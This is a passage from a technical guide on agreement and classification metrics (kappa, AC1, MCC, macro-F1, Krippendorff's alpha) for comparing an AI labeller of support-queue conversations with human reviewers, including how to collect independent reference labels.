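*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how κ can change while the agreement rate stays the same. In its example, two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 (88%). Of these matches, 52 were "yes" and one was "no", and κ was 0.18. The paper then changes the matches to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements, and κ rises to 0.77.

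As with Bland's two observers, the low κ reflects genuinely weak agreement on the rarer answer. In the original table, both examiners answered "no" for only one eye, while seven other eyes got a "no" from just one examiner.

A study of AI peer reviewers shows what is at stake. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. People had written some of the reviews and AI systems the others. The scientists marked each criticism as correct or incorrect, and then rated the significance and evidence of those that passed. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same 908 criticisms independently. On correctness, the two scientists agreed as follows:

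| | Human-written criticisms | AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Number judged twice | 568 | 340 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| κ | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because the labels are skewed, and they describe the agreement on correctness as almost perfect. The agreement on human-written criticisms is barely better than chance when measured by κ.

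The published figures are enough to explain the difference. For human-written criticisms, an agreement of 84.7% and a κ of 0.12 imply chance agreement of about 83%. If both scientists used "incorrect" equally often, each applied it to about 10% of these criticisms, or 55 of the 568. They disagreed on 87, which leaves about 11 that both marked as incorrect. So when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed about one time in five. For AI-written criticisms, the same calculation shows that the other agreed just over half the time.

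That is a large difference in how reliable a verdict of "incorrect" is, and AC1 hardly reflects it. The difference matters because the study compares reviewers by the percentage of their criticisms that are correct: 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper, and between 81.9% and 86.2% for the three AI systems. Disagreements over single criticisms may largely average out in these percentages, but one scientist's verdict that a particular human-written criticism is wrong is weak evidence.

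### Gwet's AC1

AC1 is the unweighted form of AC2. It has the same structure as κ,

AC1 = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − e)

but replaces chance agreement with

e = Σ π(1 − π) / (K − 1)

where K is the number of labels and π is the average of the two raters' shares for each label. With two labels, e is 2π(1 − π). It can't exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, and it shrinks towards 0 as one label takes over. κ's chance agreement moves the other way, towards 1. When both raters use the labels equally often, e is the rate at which independent raters would disagree.

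AC1's supporters can point to tables in which one or two items largely determine κ. Suppose two reviewers check 100 labels, both approve 98 of them, and each rejects one that the other approves. Their κ is −0.01. If one reviewer also rejects the label the other rejected, κ rises to 0.66, while AC1 rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. The paper *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who recommend AC1 when labels are skewed and samples are small. In those simulations, AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of κ.

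Some researchers also reject how κ defines chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* points out that nobody observes chance agreement. It comes from a model of how raters would label if they had no shared judgment, and κ's model is only one option. Two careful reviewers who approve nearly everything because nearly everything is fine aren't guessing, so it may seem unfair to deduct 98 points from their agreement. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) measures agreement between language models that decide which studies belong in a literature review, and it uses AC1 for this kind of reason. According to the paper, a few mistakes would make κ fall close to 0 on such imbalanced data.

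The main objection, which *Multi-Label Agreement* attributes to Vach and Gerke, is that AC1 measures something different from κ and so can't repair it. AC1 also depends on prevalence. For the 60 eyes, it is 0.86 on the original table, where the examiners share almost no "no" verdicts, and 0.77 on the balanced one.

AC1 is also high for raters who agree only by chance. Two people who each flag 10% of items at random would have an AC1 of 0.78. Two scientists who marked human-written criticisms as incorrect at random, at the rate implied by Kim and colleagues' figures, would have 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the real scientists.

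For this reason, the verbal scale that Landis and Koch wrote for κ doesn't apply to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the scale inappropriate for AC1 and says that AC1 and κ values can't be compared. Kim and colleagues' "almost perfect" comes from that scale, but they also publish raw agreement and κ next to AC1, so readers can check the description.

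For the company, the objection to AC2 is just as decisive against AC1. When the labels in the second sample are reduced to self-harm and everything else, the AI finds 3 of the 8 self-harm conversations and has an AC1 of 0.95. An AI that never flagged self-harm would score higher, at 0.96, because AC1 is close to raw agreement when labels are this skewed.

### Which statistic to use

Each of these statistics answers a different question about the company's self-harm labels:

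| Question | Statistic | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the AI and the reference match? | Raw agreement | 95.5% |
| How far does their agreement go from chance towards perfect? | κ | 0.38 |
| How strongly do the AI's flags go with the reference's? | MCC | 0.38 |
| Does the AI flag as often as the reference? | Flagging rates | 3.5% and 4% |
| How many real cases does the AI find? | Recall | 3 of 8 |
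| How many of its flags are right? | Precision | 3 of 7 |

κ is the better choice when the company wants to compare the AI's agreement with the agreement between its own reviewers, since published studies usually report human agreement as κ and its scale has a plain meaning. It also suits labels that trigger a fixed response, because there a difference in flagging rates is itself an error. MCC suits an early comparison of systems whose flagging rates the company can still adjust, since a mismatch lowers it less.

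Reporting both kappa and Matthews correlation is harmless if the flagging rates are next to them. But similar values aren't independent evidence of agreement, because both are calculated from the same numerator.

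## What macro-F1 adds for rare categories

Matthews correlation (MCC) gives common categories more influence than rare ones, while macro-F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, gives them all the same weight:

macro-F1 = (1 / K) × Σ [2 × correct / (AI count + reference count)]

K is the number of categories, and the two counts are how often the AI and the reference use each label. For the category labels in the company's second sample:

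| Category | Correct | AI count | Reference count | F1 | F1 with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 172 | 184 | 180 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Privacy | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 7 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The last column shows what the AI would score on average if someone shuffled its 200 labels among the conversations. The 0.95 for "general" is barely above its shuffled score, while the 0.40 for self-harm is more than ten times its shuffled score. Opitz shows that guessing can't score a macro-F1 above 1/K on average when there are K categories, so with three categories the baseline for a macro-F1 of 0.61 is 0.33, not 0. An AI that always answers "general" gets a macro-F1 of 0.32.

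### When macro-F1 and MCC disagree

Two more invented systems show why macro-F1 belongs next to MCC. They are called B and C here but have nothing to do with the earlier systems that had those letters. Both label the conversations in the second sample. System B gets every general and privacy conversation right and labels all 8 self-harm conversations "general":

| Reference category | B: general | B: privacy | B: self-harm | F1 |
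|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 180 | 0 | 0 | 360 / 368 = 0.98 |
| Privacy | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 / 24 = 1.00 |
| Self-harm | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 8 = 0.00 |

System C makes more errors but finds most of the conversations in every category:

| Reference category | C: general | C: privacy | C: self-harm | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 170 | 5 | 5 | 340 / 355 = 0.96 |
| Privacy | 3 | 9 | 0 | 18 / 26 = 0.69 |
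| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 / 19 = 0.63 |

Macro-F1 is 0.66 for system B and 0.76 for system C. For MCC, B has an accuracy of 0.960 and a chance agreement of 0.8496, while C has 0.925 and 0.7939:

MCC of B = (0.9600 − 0.8496) / √(0.1128 × 0.1848) = 0.76

MCC of C = (0.9250 − 0.7939) / √(0.2265 × 0.1848) = 0.64

MCC therefore ranks system B, which misses every self-harm conversation, above system C. B makes 8 errors and C makes 15, and self-harm accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the reference labels, so missing all of it lowers B's MCC only a little. Macro-F1 reverses the ranking because it weights all categories equally, not because it uses F1. Macro-averaged MCC, with B's undefined value for self-harm set to 0, also ranks C higher, at 0.64 to B's 0.59.

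Which system is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a self-harm conversation than to make any other error. If a miss is *c* times as bad, B's errors total 8*c* and C's total 2*c* + 13. System C is better when *c* is above about 2.2, and most people running a support queue would readily agree that it is.

The company can still overlook a missed category if it looks only at macro-F1. Macro-F1 also ranks system B above the company's own AI, by 0.66 to 0.61, although the company's AI finds 3 of the 8 self-harm conversations and B finds none. B's perfect score on privacy makes up for its 0 on self-harm. With three categories, a system that misses one completely can still score almost 0.67, and with ten it can score almost 0.90. The company should publish each category's F1 score next to the average.

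An additional mistake never raises macro-F1, which is one advantage it has over both MCC and kappa. In the earlier nine-item example, one more mistake raises MCC but lowers macro-F1 from 0.50 to 0.41.

### Macro recall and weighted F1

Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, is the plain average of the recalls for each category. It is the probability that the AI is right about a conversation drawn at random from a randomly chosen category. The table also includes weighted F1, which gives common categories more weight.

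| | Company's AI | Always "general" | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.41 | undefined | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Macro recall | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Weighted F1 stays close to accuracy because "general" has 90% of the weight. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 items in classes of 800, 150 and 50. Accuracy is 0.890 and weighted F1 is 0.888, but macro-F1 is 0.707 because the smallest class has an F1 of only 0.444. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy. Accuracy is easier to explain and, unlike weighted F1, can't rise when the AI makes another mistake.

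Macro recall is a stronger alternative, but it penalizes over-flagging too lightly. An AI that labels 60 of the 180 general conversations as self-harm but gets everything else right has a macro recall of 0.89, higher than system C's, although only 8 of its 68 self-harm flags are correct. Its macro-F1 is 0.67, lower than C's, because the false alarms reduce its F1 for self-harm to 0.21.

A system can also have a good macro recall and still do poorly on one category. The 2017 tweet-sorting contest chose its winners by macro recall, and one of the two winners had recalls of 0.88, 0.51 and 0.65 on the three classes. The fifth-place system had 0.70, 0.64 and 0.67. For tasks in which every class matters, Opitz suggests the geometric mean of the recalls. This is the K-th root of the product of the K recalls, so a single recall of 0 makes the score 0. In the table above, it is the only average that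 puts the company's AI ahead of system B.

### Equal weights and prevalence

*Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), which tests language models on sorting software requirements, chooses macro-F1 for imbalanced data because it "treats all classes equally". Macro-F1 does give each category's F1 the same weight, but that F1 still depends on how common the other categories are, because false alarms come from items in those categories.

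Suppose the queue had ten times as many general conversations and systems B and C made errors at the same rates within each category:

| | 180 general conversations | 1,800 general conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, system B | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1, system C | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Macro recall, system B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Macro recall, system C | 0.81 | 0.81 |

System B now has the best macro-F1. System C still finds 6 of the 8 self-harm conversations, but its false alarms for self-harm have increased from 5 to 50, which lowers its F1 for that category from 0.63 to 0.19. F1 can also fall sharply when a class becomes rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same. For a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, Baygin and colleagues calculate an F1 of 0.842 when half the items are positive and 0.016 when one in a thousand is.

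As with kappa, the drop reflects a real problem, because only about one in nine of system C's self-harm flags in the larger queue is correct. But it also means that macro-F1 from a sample with extra self-harm conversations is likely to be too high for the ordinary queue. Reweighting the categories to be equally common, as described for kappa, avoids this and gives a macro-F1 of 0.56 for system B and 0.82 for system C, whatever the size of the general category.

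### Small categories

Macro-F1 gives a category of 8 conversations a third of the weight, so the result depends heavily on those 8. The company's AI found 3 of them. If it had found only 1 and labelled the other two "general", macro-F1 would be 0.52. If it had found 5, macro-F1 would be 0.67. Accuracy would only move from 0.89 to 0.91 over the same range. Macro-F1 doesn't show that one of its three scores comes from so few conversations, so the reference count for each category and an interval have to appear beside it.

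### Misses and false alarms

Macro-F1, like F1, weights misses and false alarms equally. The company's AI has an F1 of 0.40 for self-harm, and a system that found all 8 self-harm conversations but raised 24 false alarms would have the same score.

Baygin and colleagues show that F1 can be a poor guide to choosing a cutoff when misses cost much more than false alarms. They applied five cutoffs to the same simulated scores, with a miss costing 20 times as much as a false alarm. The cutoff chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1 on the test data, 0.738, but also the highest cost, 473.5 per 1,000 items. The cutoff with the lowest cost, 274.0, had the lowest F1, 0.515. Across all five cutoffs, a higher F1 came with a higher cost. This result depends on the cost ratio, and a smaller ratio would favour stricter cutoffs.

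F-beta lets the evaluator choose the balance:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

*Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) gives F2 as the usual choice when recall matters more and F0.5 when precision does. A miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in F2 and a quarter as much in F0.5. For self-harm, the company's AI has an F2 of 0.38, and the system that finds all 8 cases has 0.63. On F0.5, the company's AI scores higher, with 0.42 against 0.29.

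Averaging F2 over all categories is less useful. Each conversation has only one label, so every false alarm for self-harm is also a miss for another category, and F2 gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm. The company should use F2 only for self-harm and keep F1 for the macro average.

### Two formulas with the same name

Researchers use "macro-F1" for two different calculations. The one above computes F1 for each category and then averages the scores. Grandini and colleagues instead average precision and recall separately over the categories and take the harmonic mean of the two averages.

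The two formulas often give similar results. Both round to 0.61 for the company's AI and to 0.76 for system C. They differ more when some categories have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. For example, the AI that labels 60 general conversations as self-harm has perfect precision on "general" and perfect recall on self-harm. It gets 0.67 from the first formula and 0.79 from the second.

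The second formula multiplies each category's precision by every category's recall, so high precision in one category can offset low precision in another. Opitz and Burst (2019) prove in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second formula never gives a lower value than the first, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every category. The gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of categories is even, and to 0.44 when there are three.

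In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a classifier sorts 10,200 items into two classes and gets 200 right. If all 10,000 errors are in the same direction, the first formula gives 0.02 and the second gives 0.50. If the errors are split evenly between the two directions, both give 0.02. For this reason, they recommend the first formula, which averages the class scores, and want researchers to at least say which formula they used.

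The two formulas seldom produce scores that far apart for real systems, but small gaps can decide a ranking. In the tweet-sorting contest, three of the eight leading systems had a macro-F1 of 0.660 by the first formula. By the second, their scores were 0.678, 0.669 and 0.661.

Readers often can't find out which formula a paper used. Opitz surveyed 42 papers in which organizers of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, described a classification task and how they scored it. Macro-F1 was the most common metric, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their metric, and 73.8% justified their choice with only a stock phrase such as "as is standard" or not at all. One team later wrote that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organizers used the other macro-F1 formula.

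### Absent categories and unreadable answers

A category that neither the AI nor the reference uses has an undefined F1 (0/0). According to the documentation for *f1_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the default is to average only over labels that occur in the data. If the user supplies a fixed list of labels, the function by default scores an absent label as 0. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, counting an absent label as 0 instead of leaving it out lowers macro-F1 from 0.667 to 0.444 for the same predictions.

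The company could run into this in any week without a self-harm conversation. If the F1 scores for "general" and "privacy" were again 0.95 and 0.48, macro-F1 would be 0.71 with the labels taken from the data and 0.47 with a fixed list. A single false alarm for self-harm would also lower the 0.71 to about 0.47, because the category would then occur in the data and have an F1 of 0. scikit-learn can also leave undefined scores out of the average, which is the most sensible option as long as the report names the missing category.

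*Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), on sorting defects in silicon wafers, states its scoring rules unusually clearly. It scores an absent class as 0 and averages over a fixed list of nine classes. It also reports a macro-F1 for the eight defect classes alone, so that the class for wafers without a defect pattern can't raise the average. It computes this second score only on wafers that have a defect, so false alarms on the other wafers don't lower it. The company could likewise leave "general" out of its average, which would give its AI 0.44, system B 0.50 and system C 0.66. But it should keep routine conversations in the calculation, because most false alarms in a support queue come from them.

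Language models sometimes give answers that contain no usable label. If the company recorded these answers as "none", scikit-learn would by default treat "none" as a fourth category with an F1 of 0. One such answer to a general conversation would then lower macro-F1 from 0.61 to 0.45. Giving scikit-learn a fixed list of the three real categories avoids this drop and still counts the answer as a miss.

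*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) counts an unreadable answer as both a miss and a false alarm for every class, and calls this equivalent to a random wrong answer. Taken literally, the rule is harsher, because an ordinary wrong answer counts as a miss for only one class and a false alarm for only one other. The paper also calculates macro-F1 without the unreadable answers, but only as a diagnostic, because unreadable answers may be more common in some classes than in others.

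### Macro-F1 between two people

A category's F1 stays the same if you swap the AI's labels with the reference labels, so it doesn't require treating either set as correct. Medical researchers use the same quantity for two human raters and call it specific agreement. It is the number of items that both raters put in a category, divided by the average of the two raters' counts for that category. For self-harm, it is the probability that a label picked at random from all the self-harm labels the two raters gave is matched by the other rater's label for the same conversation.

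*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Two of them agree on 6 abnormal and 11 normal recordings, and the second calls abnormal the 3 that the first calls normal. Specific agreement is 12 / 15 = 0.80 for "abnormal" and 22 / 25 = 0.88 for "normal". The average of the two, 0.84, is the macro-F1 for two classes, and Rogot and Goldberg proposed this average as an overall index of agreement.

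The company can therefore calculate macro-F1 between two of its reviewers and use it as a benchmark for the AI. An F1 of 0.40 on self-harm looks poor if the reviewers reach 0.85 with each other, but much less so if they reach 0.45.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* objects that F1 ignores the items that both raters leave unflagged, and that its neutral value is about 0.5, while that of other agreement measures is 0. The paper proposes rescaling F1 to 2 × F1 − 1. This doesn't help with rare labels, because two raters who each flag 4% of items at random have an F1 of about 0.04, not 0.5.

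F1 ignores items that neither the reviewer nor the AI flagged, but this also matters little when a label is rare, because kappa is then close to F1. Baygin and colleagues hold F1 at 0.900 and increase the number of true negatives. Kappa rises from 0.809 with 100 true negatives to 0.890 with 1,000 and 0.899 with 10,000. For self-harm in the company's sample, F1 is 0.40 and kappa is 0.38.

With more than two reviewers, specific agreement can be averaged over all pairs, or its numerators and denominators can be averaged separately and then divided. The second method gives more weight to pairs that use the label often. For the five obstetricians in the example, the two methods give 0.69 and 0.66 for "abnormal". One of the five called 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others called between 30% and 45% abnormal. Without that obstetrician, both methods give 0.83. Vanbelle and colleagues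 say researchers generally prefer the second method, partly because it allows a formula for the confidence interval. *Specific agreement on ordinal and multiple nominal outcomes* (de Vet, Mullender and Eekhout, 2018) extends specific agreement to several raters who use more than two categories, as the company's reviewers do.

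## Getting independent labels from several reviewers

The company can use the agreement between its reviewers as a benchmark for the AI only if the reviewers label independently and the company measures their agreement before they settle their differences.

### Definitions and a pilot

Reviewers first need a written definition of each escalation level, including examples that fall just on either side of a boundary. Without these, they fill the gaps with their own rules. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled texts from 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 language models do the same. On one task, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic explained below, was only 0.27 among the three researchers. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed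 cases, then labelled the same texts again. Alpha rose to 0.64. Familiarity with the texts may explain part of the gain, but labels from most of the recent models also agreed better with the researchers' labels under the new instructions, even though the models retained nothing from the first round.

Some rules raise agreement without making the labels better. If the company told its reviewers to give every doubtful conversation level 0, they would agree more often and miss more people in trouble. For this reason, Nakamura and colleagues warn against forcing unclear texts into a category.

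A pilot shows where the definitions fail. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, a study of how language models answer people who seek mental-health support. Three clinical experts wrote the coding scheme and seven graduate trainees applied it, which tests whether the written definitions work for people who didn't write them. After some practice, the trainees coded a set of items independently, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then coded another set independently. Six moved closer to the experts' consensus, by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The seventh moved 0.9 points further away, and the researchers left that trainee out of the final panel.

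Leaving out the reviewer who disagrees most will usually raise agreement among the rest. The company should write down its grounds for excluding a reviewer before the pilot, and report agreement with and without anyone it excludes. It should also keep the pilot conversations out of the main sample, because the reviewers have already discussed them. Any rule the reviewers settle on in discussion has to go into the written definitions, and the AI has to receive the same text. Nakamura and colleagues skipped such discussions so that the reviewers wouldn't have information that the models weren't given, but they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more.

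### Labelling without seeing other answers

In the main round, each reviewer works alone. A reviewer who can see a colleague's label may defer to it, and the two labels then count as agreement although only one person made a judgment.

Seeing the AI's label does more damage, because it distorts the comparison the company wants to make. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, in which five people labeled each of 200 quotes from community discussions about COVID-19. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and some saw none. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of people who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of those who saw its suggestions as text. When the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance, the five people unanimously accepted 38% of them, compared with the 8% that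 all five chose without suggestions. The number of quotes given one label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per quote without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Schroeder and colleagues chose a deliberately ambiguous task and note that experts may be harder to sway. Even so, a rise of 0.32 in F1 is larger than most differences between competing AI systems, so the company should hide the AI's labels completely, including indirect signs such as a queue that puts conversations the AI labeled urgent at the top.

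*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) is a good example of this step. An expert labelled 320 chatbot responses, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the AI judge's. On one fine-grained label, κ was only 0.54 between the two experts, so the κ of 0.52 between the AI and the first expert is less weak than it looks alone.

### Labelling the same item twice

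Reviewers also disagree with themselves. The company can measure this by putting a few conversations into each reviewer's list twice, well apart.

Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tested AI judges of a drug-discovery assistant at AstraZeneca in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*. Five experts scored the assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, each with three possible labels, and five of the questions appeared twice. Experts gave the same label both times in 82% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The mean pairwise weighted kappa between different experts was 0.59. If these figures are roughly right, much of the disagreement between experts comes from individual experts being inconsistent with themselves. The self-agreement estimate is rough because only five questions were repeated, and it may be too high because experts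 could remember their earlier labels and repeat them.

The experts' overall agreement also hid large differences between the four qualities. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.54 for all the scores together and 0.63 for completeness, but between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three. Pooling raised the overall figure because some qualities generally score higher than others, and the pooled kappa counts the experts' agreement on that difference. On whether the assistant had stayed within its scope, one expert marked a single answer "below target" and another marked 13. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this gap to different readings of the scoring rules, which a pilot can catch. The company should likewise calculate agreement separately for escalation levels and categories.

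### Measuring agreement among three reviewers

Suppose reviewers A, B and C give these levels to ten conversations (the labels are invented):

| Conversation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The simplest summary is the mean pairwise QWK. QWK is 0.90 for A and B, 0.80 for A and C, and 0.88 for B and C, so the mean is 0.86. The three separate values are worth publishing too, because they show that A and C agree least.

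Krippendorff's alpha handles all the reviewers at once:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

With squared distances, the observed disagreement is the average squared distance between two reviewers' labels for the same conversation. Ten conversations with three pairs of labels each give 30 pairs. Their squared distances add up to 10, so the average is 0.33. The expected disagreement is the average squared distance over all pairs of the 30 labels, regardless of reviewer or conversation. Here it is 2.41, so α = 1 − 0.33 / 2.41 = 0.86, almost the same as the mean pairwise QWK.

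Alpha also has an ordinal version, which replaces each level with its average rank among all 30 labels and squares the differences between ranks. Levels 0 to 3 have average ranks of 7.5, 18, 24 and 28.5, and α is 0.89. This version doesn't assume that the levels are equally spaced, but it makes the gaps depend on how common each level is. The step from 0 to 1 is 10.5 ranks and the step from 2 to 3 is 4.5. After squaring, a disagreement over whether to log a conversation counts more than five times as much as one over whether somebody must respond at once. The company has the opposite priorities, so it should use squared distances between the levels instead and report that choice.

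Fleiss' kappa has the same form as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all the reviewers. Here 23 of the 30 pairs match, or 77%, and chance agreement is 32%, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.66. It is much lower than the other figures because, like Cohen's kappa, it ignores the order of the levels. It therefore suits the company's categories better than its escalation levels.

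For labels with two values, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation between alpha and Fleiss' kappa (κF) for N items and R raters:

α = κF + (1 − κF) / (NR)

The small extra term appears because alpha never pairs a label with itself when it calculates expected disagreement. With a κF of 0.6, 100 items and three raters, the difference is 0.0013. The same algebra works for any number of unordered categories if alpha counts every mismatch equally. In the ten-conversation example, that version of alpha is 0.67 and κF is 0.66, so reporting both would add nothing.

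Missing labels can determine which statistic to use. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item. Mean pairwise QWK still works with a few gaps, but it becomes unreliable when many reviewers each label a handful of conversations and few pairs of reviewers label the same ones. Alpha uses every item that has at least two labels, regardless of which reviewers gave them.

Alpha can't correct for why labels are missing, though. If C had skipped conversation 9, the hardest of the ten, alpha with squared distances would have risen from 0.86 to 0.91.

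The company has to calculate these figures from the original labels. Once the reviewers have discussed conversations 5, 7 and 9 and settled on a level for each, every statistic will be 1.00, regardless of how well they agreed at first. The company should keep the original labels on file next to the final ones.

### Majority vote, mean score or adjudicated label

The company can turn each conversation's three labels into one reference label in several ways. Suppose an expert adjudicates the three disputed conversations and chooses the highest label each time, because one reviewer had noticed a warning sign that the others missed. The AI matches all three reviewers on the other seven conversations.

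| Conversation | Reviewers | Majority | Mean | Adjudicated | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 2.00 | 3 | 2 |

The AI matches the majority label on all nine conversations that have one, with a QWK of 1.00. The continuous form of QWK is 0.99 against the mean label. The AI matches the adjudicated label on seven of ten conversations, with a QWK of 0.88, and all three errors are under-escalations.

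A majority vote is easy to take and filters out one reviewer's slips, but it also overrules a reviewer who was the only one to read carefully. It needs a rule for ties as well. Granqvist and colleagues gave tied answers the lowest score, which was the strict choice for judging quality. For escalation levels, the cautious choice is the highest level. Nobody knows in advance what a good score against the majority label would be. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual humans disagree with the majority label too, so even a human reviewer wouldn't score perfectly.

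The mean keeps some information about disagreement, since 1.33 shows that at least one reviewer chose a level above 1. But averaging treats the steps between levels as equal, and no action in the support queue corresponds to 1.33. The mean also doesn't distinguish three reviewers who all chose 2 from three who chose 1, 2 and 3, since it is 2 in both cases.

Averaging also tends to raise agreement by cancelling out individual quirks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the intraclass correlation between the students' mean and the models' mean was 0.853. Between individual models and the students' mean, it ranged from 0.596 to 0.816. A company that plans to use one model should therefore look at that model's own correlation.

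The main purpose of the study was to see whether the grading scale matters. The students and models scored every item on three scales, and could use fractions on all of them:

| Scale | Human-AI intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0-to-5 scale gives the best overall alignment, but the differences between scales are modest for 150 items. The best scale also varied by task, with 0 to 100 best for judging how similar two sentences are and 0 to 10 best for open-ended questions. The difference between tasks is a firmer finding because it was far larger. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for open-ended questions. The company's levels correspond to actions, so it can't freely change how many there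 are, but it should give the AI and the reviewers the same scale.

An adjudicated label is usually the best reference when the definitions settle the answer, because someone has re-examined the evidence. Adjudication takes more work, however, and can turn one expert's habits into the standard. The adjudicator should see the reviewers' reasons but not the AI's label, and should also check some conversations where everyone agreed.

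The choice of items for adjudication also affects the result. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies speakers' attributes from text, showed annotators the model's answers only after they had judged the items themselves. An expert then reviewed a subset chosen for its disagreements and set the final labels. This order protects the first judgments from anchoring. But if a company adjudicates only the items on which the AI and the human label differ, the AI's measured accuracy can't fall, because some mismatches will become matches and errors that the AI shares with the reviewers will go unnoticed. The company should choose items based on disagreements between reviewers, regardless of the AI's labels.

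### Comparing the AI with each reviewer

Granqvist and colleagues found that the AI judges agreed better with the experts' majority vote than the experts did with one another, but they caution that the comparison isn't symmetric. The majority vote is less noisy than any single expert's labels. For a fair comparison, the company would need to compare the AI's agreement with each reviewer to the agreement between reviewers.

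Doing so can also show that the AI resembles one reviewer in particular. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) had two people check a panel of AI judges on 100 items:

| Pair | Raw agreement | κ | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 76% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| AI and annotator 1 | 76% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| AI and annotator 2 | 90% | 0.82 | 0.93 |

On the paper's main yes-or-no distinction, the AI agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. On the full scale, this was clear only for annotator 2. Only one of the two people was an expert in safety and compliance, so it matters which of them the AI resembles. An average QWK of 0.85 and the paper's three-way Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 would both hide this difference. The kappa also treats the AI as a third rater, so it doesn't measure agreement between the people alone.

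Two statistical tests build on such comparisons. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) holds out each human in turn and checks whether the AI agrees with the remaining humans about as well as the held-out human does. If the AI passes for at least half of the humans, the test supports using it in place of a human annotator. The test requires the same people to label every item. The test by Omar and colleagues needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from anyone. It repeatedly swaps one randomly chosen human label per item for the AI's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Omar and colleagues tried it on 201 combinations of an AI judge and a dataset. The AI passed in 71, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

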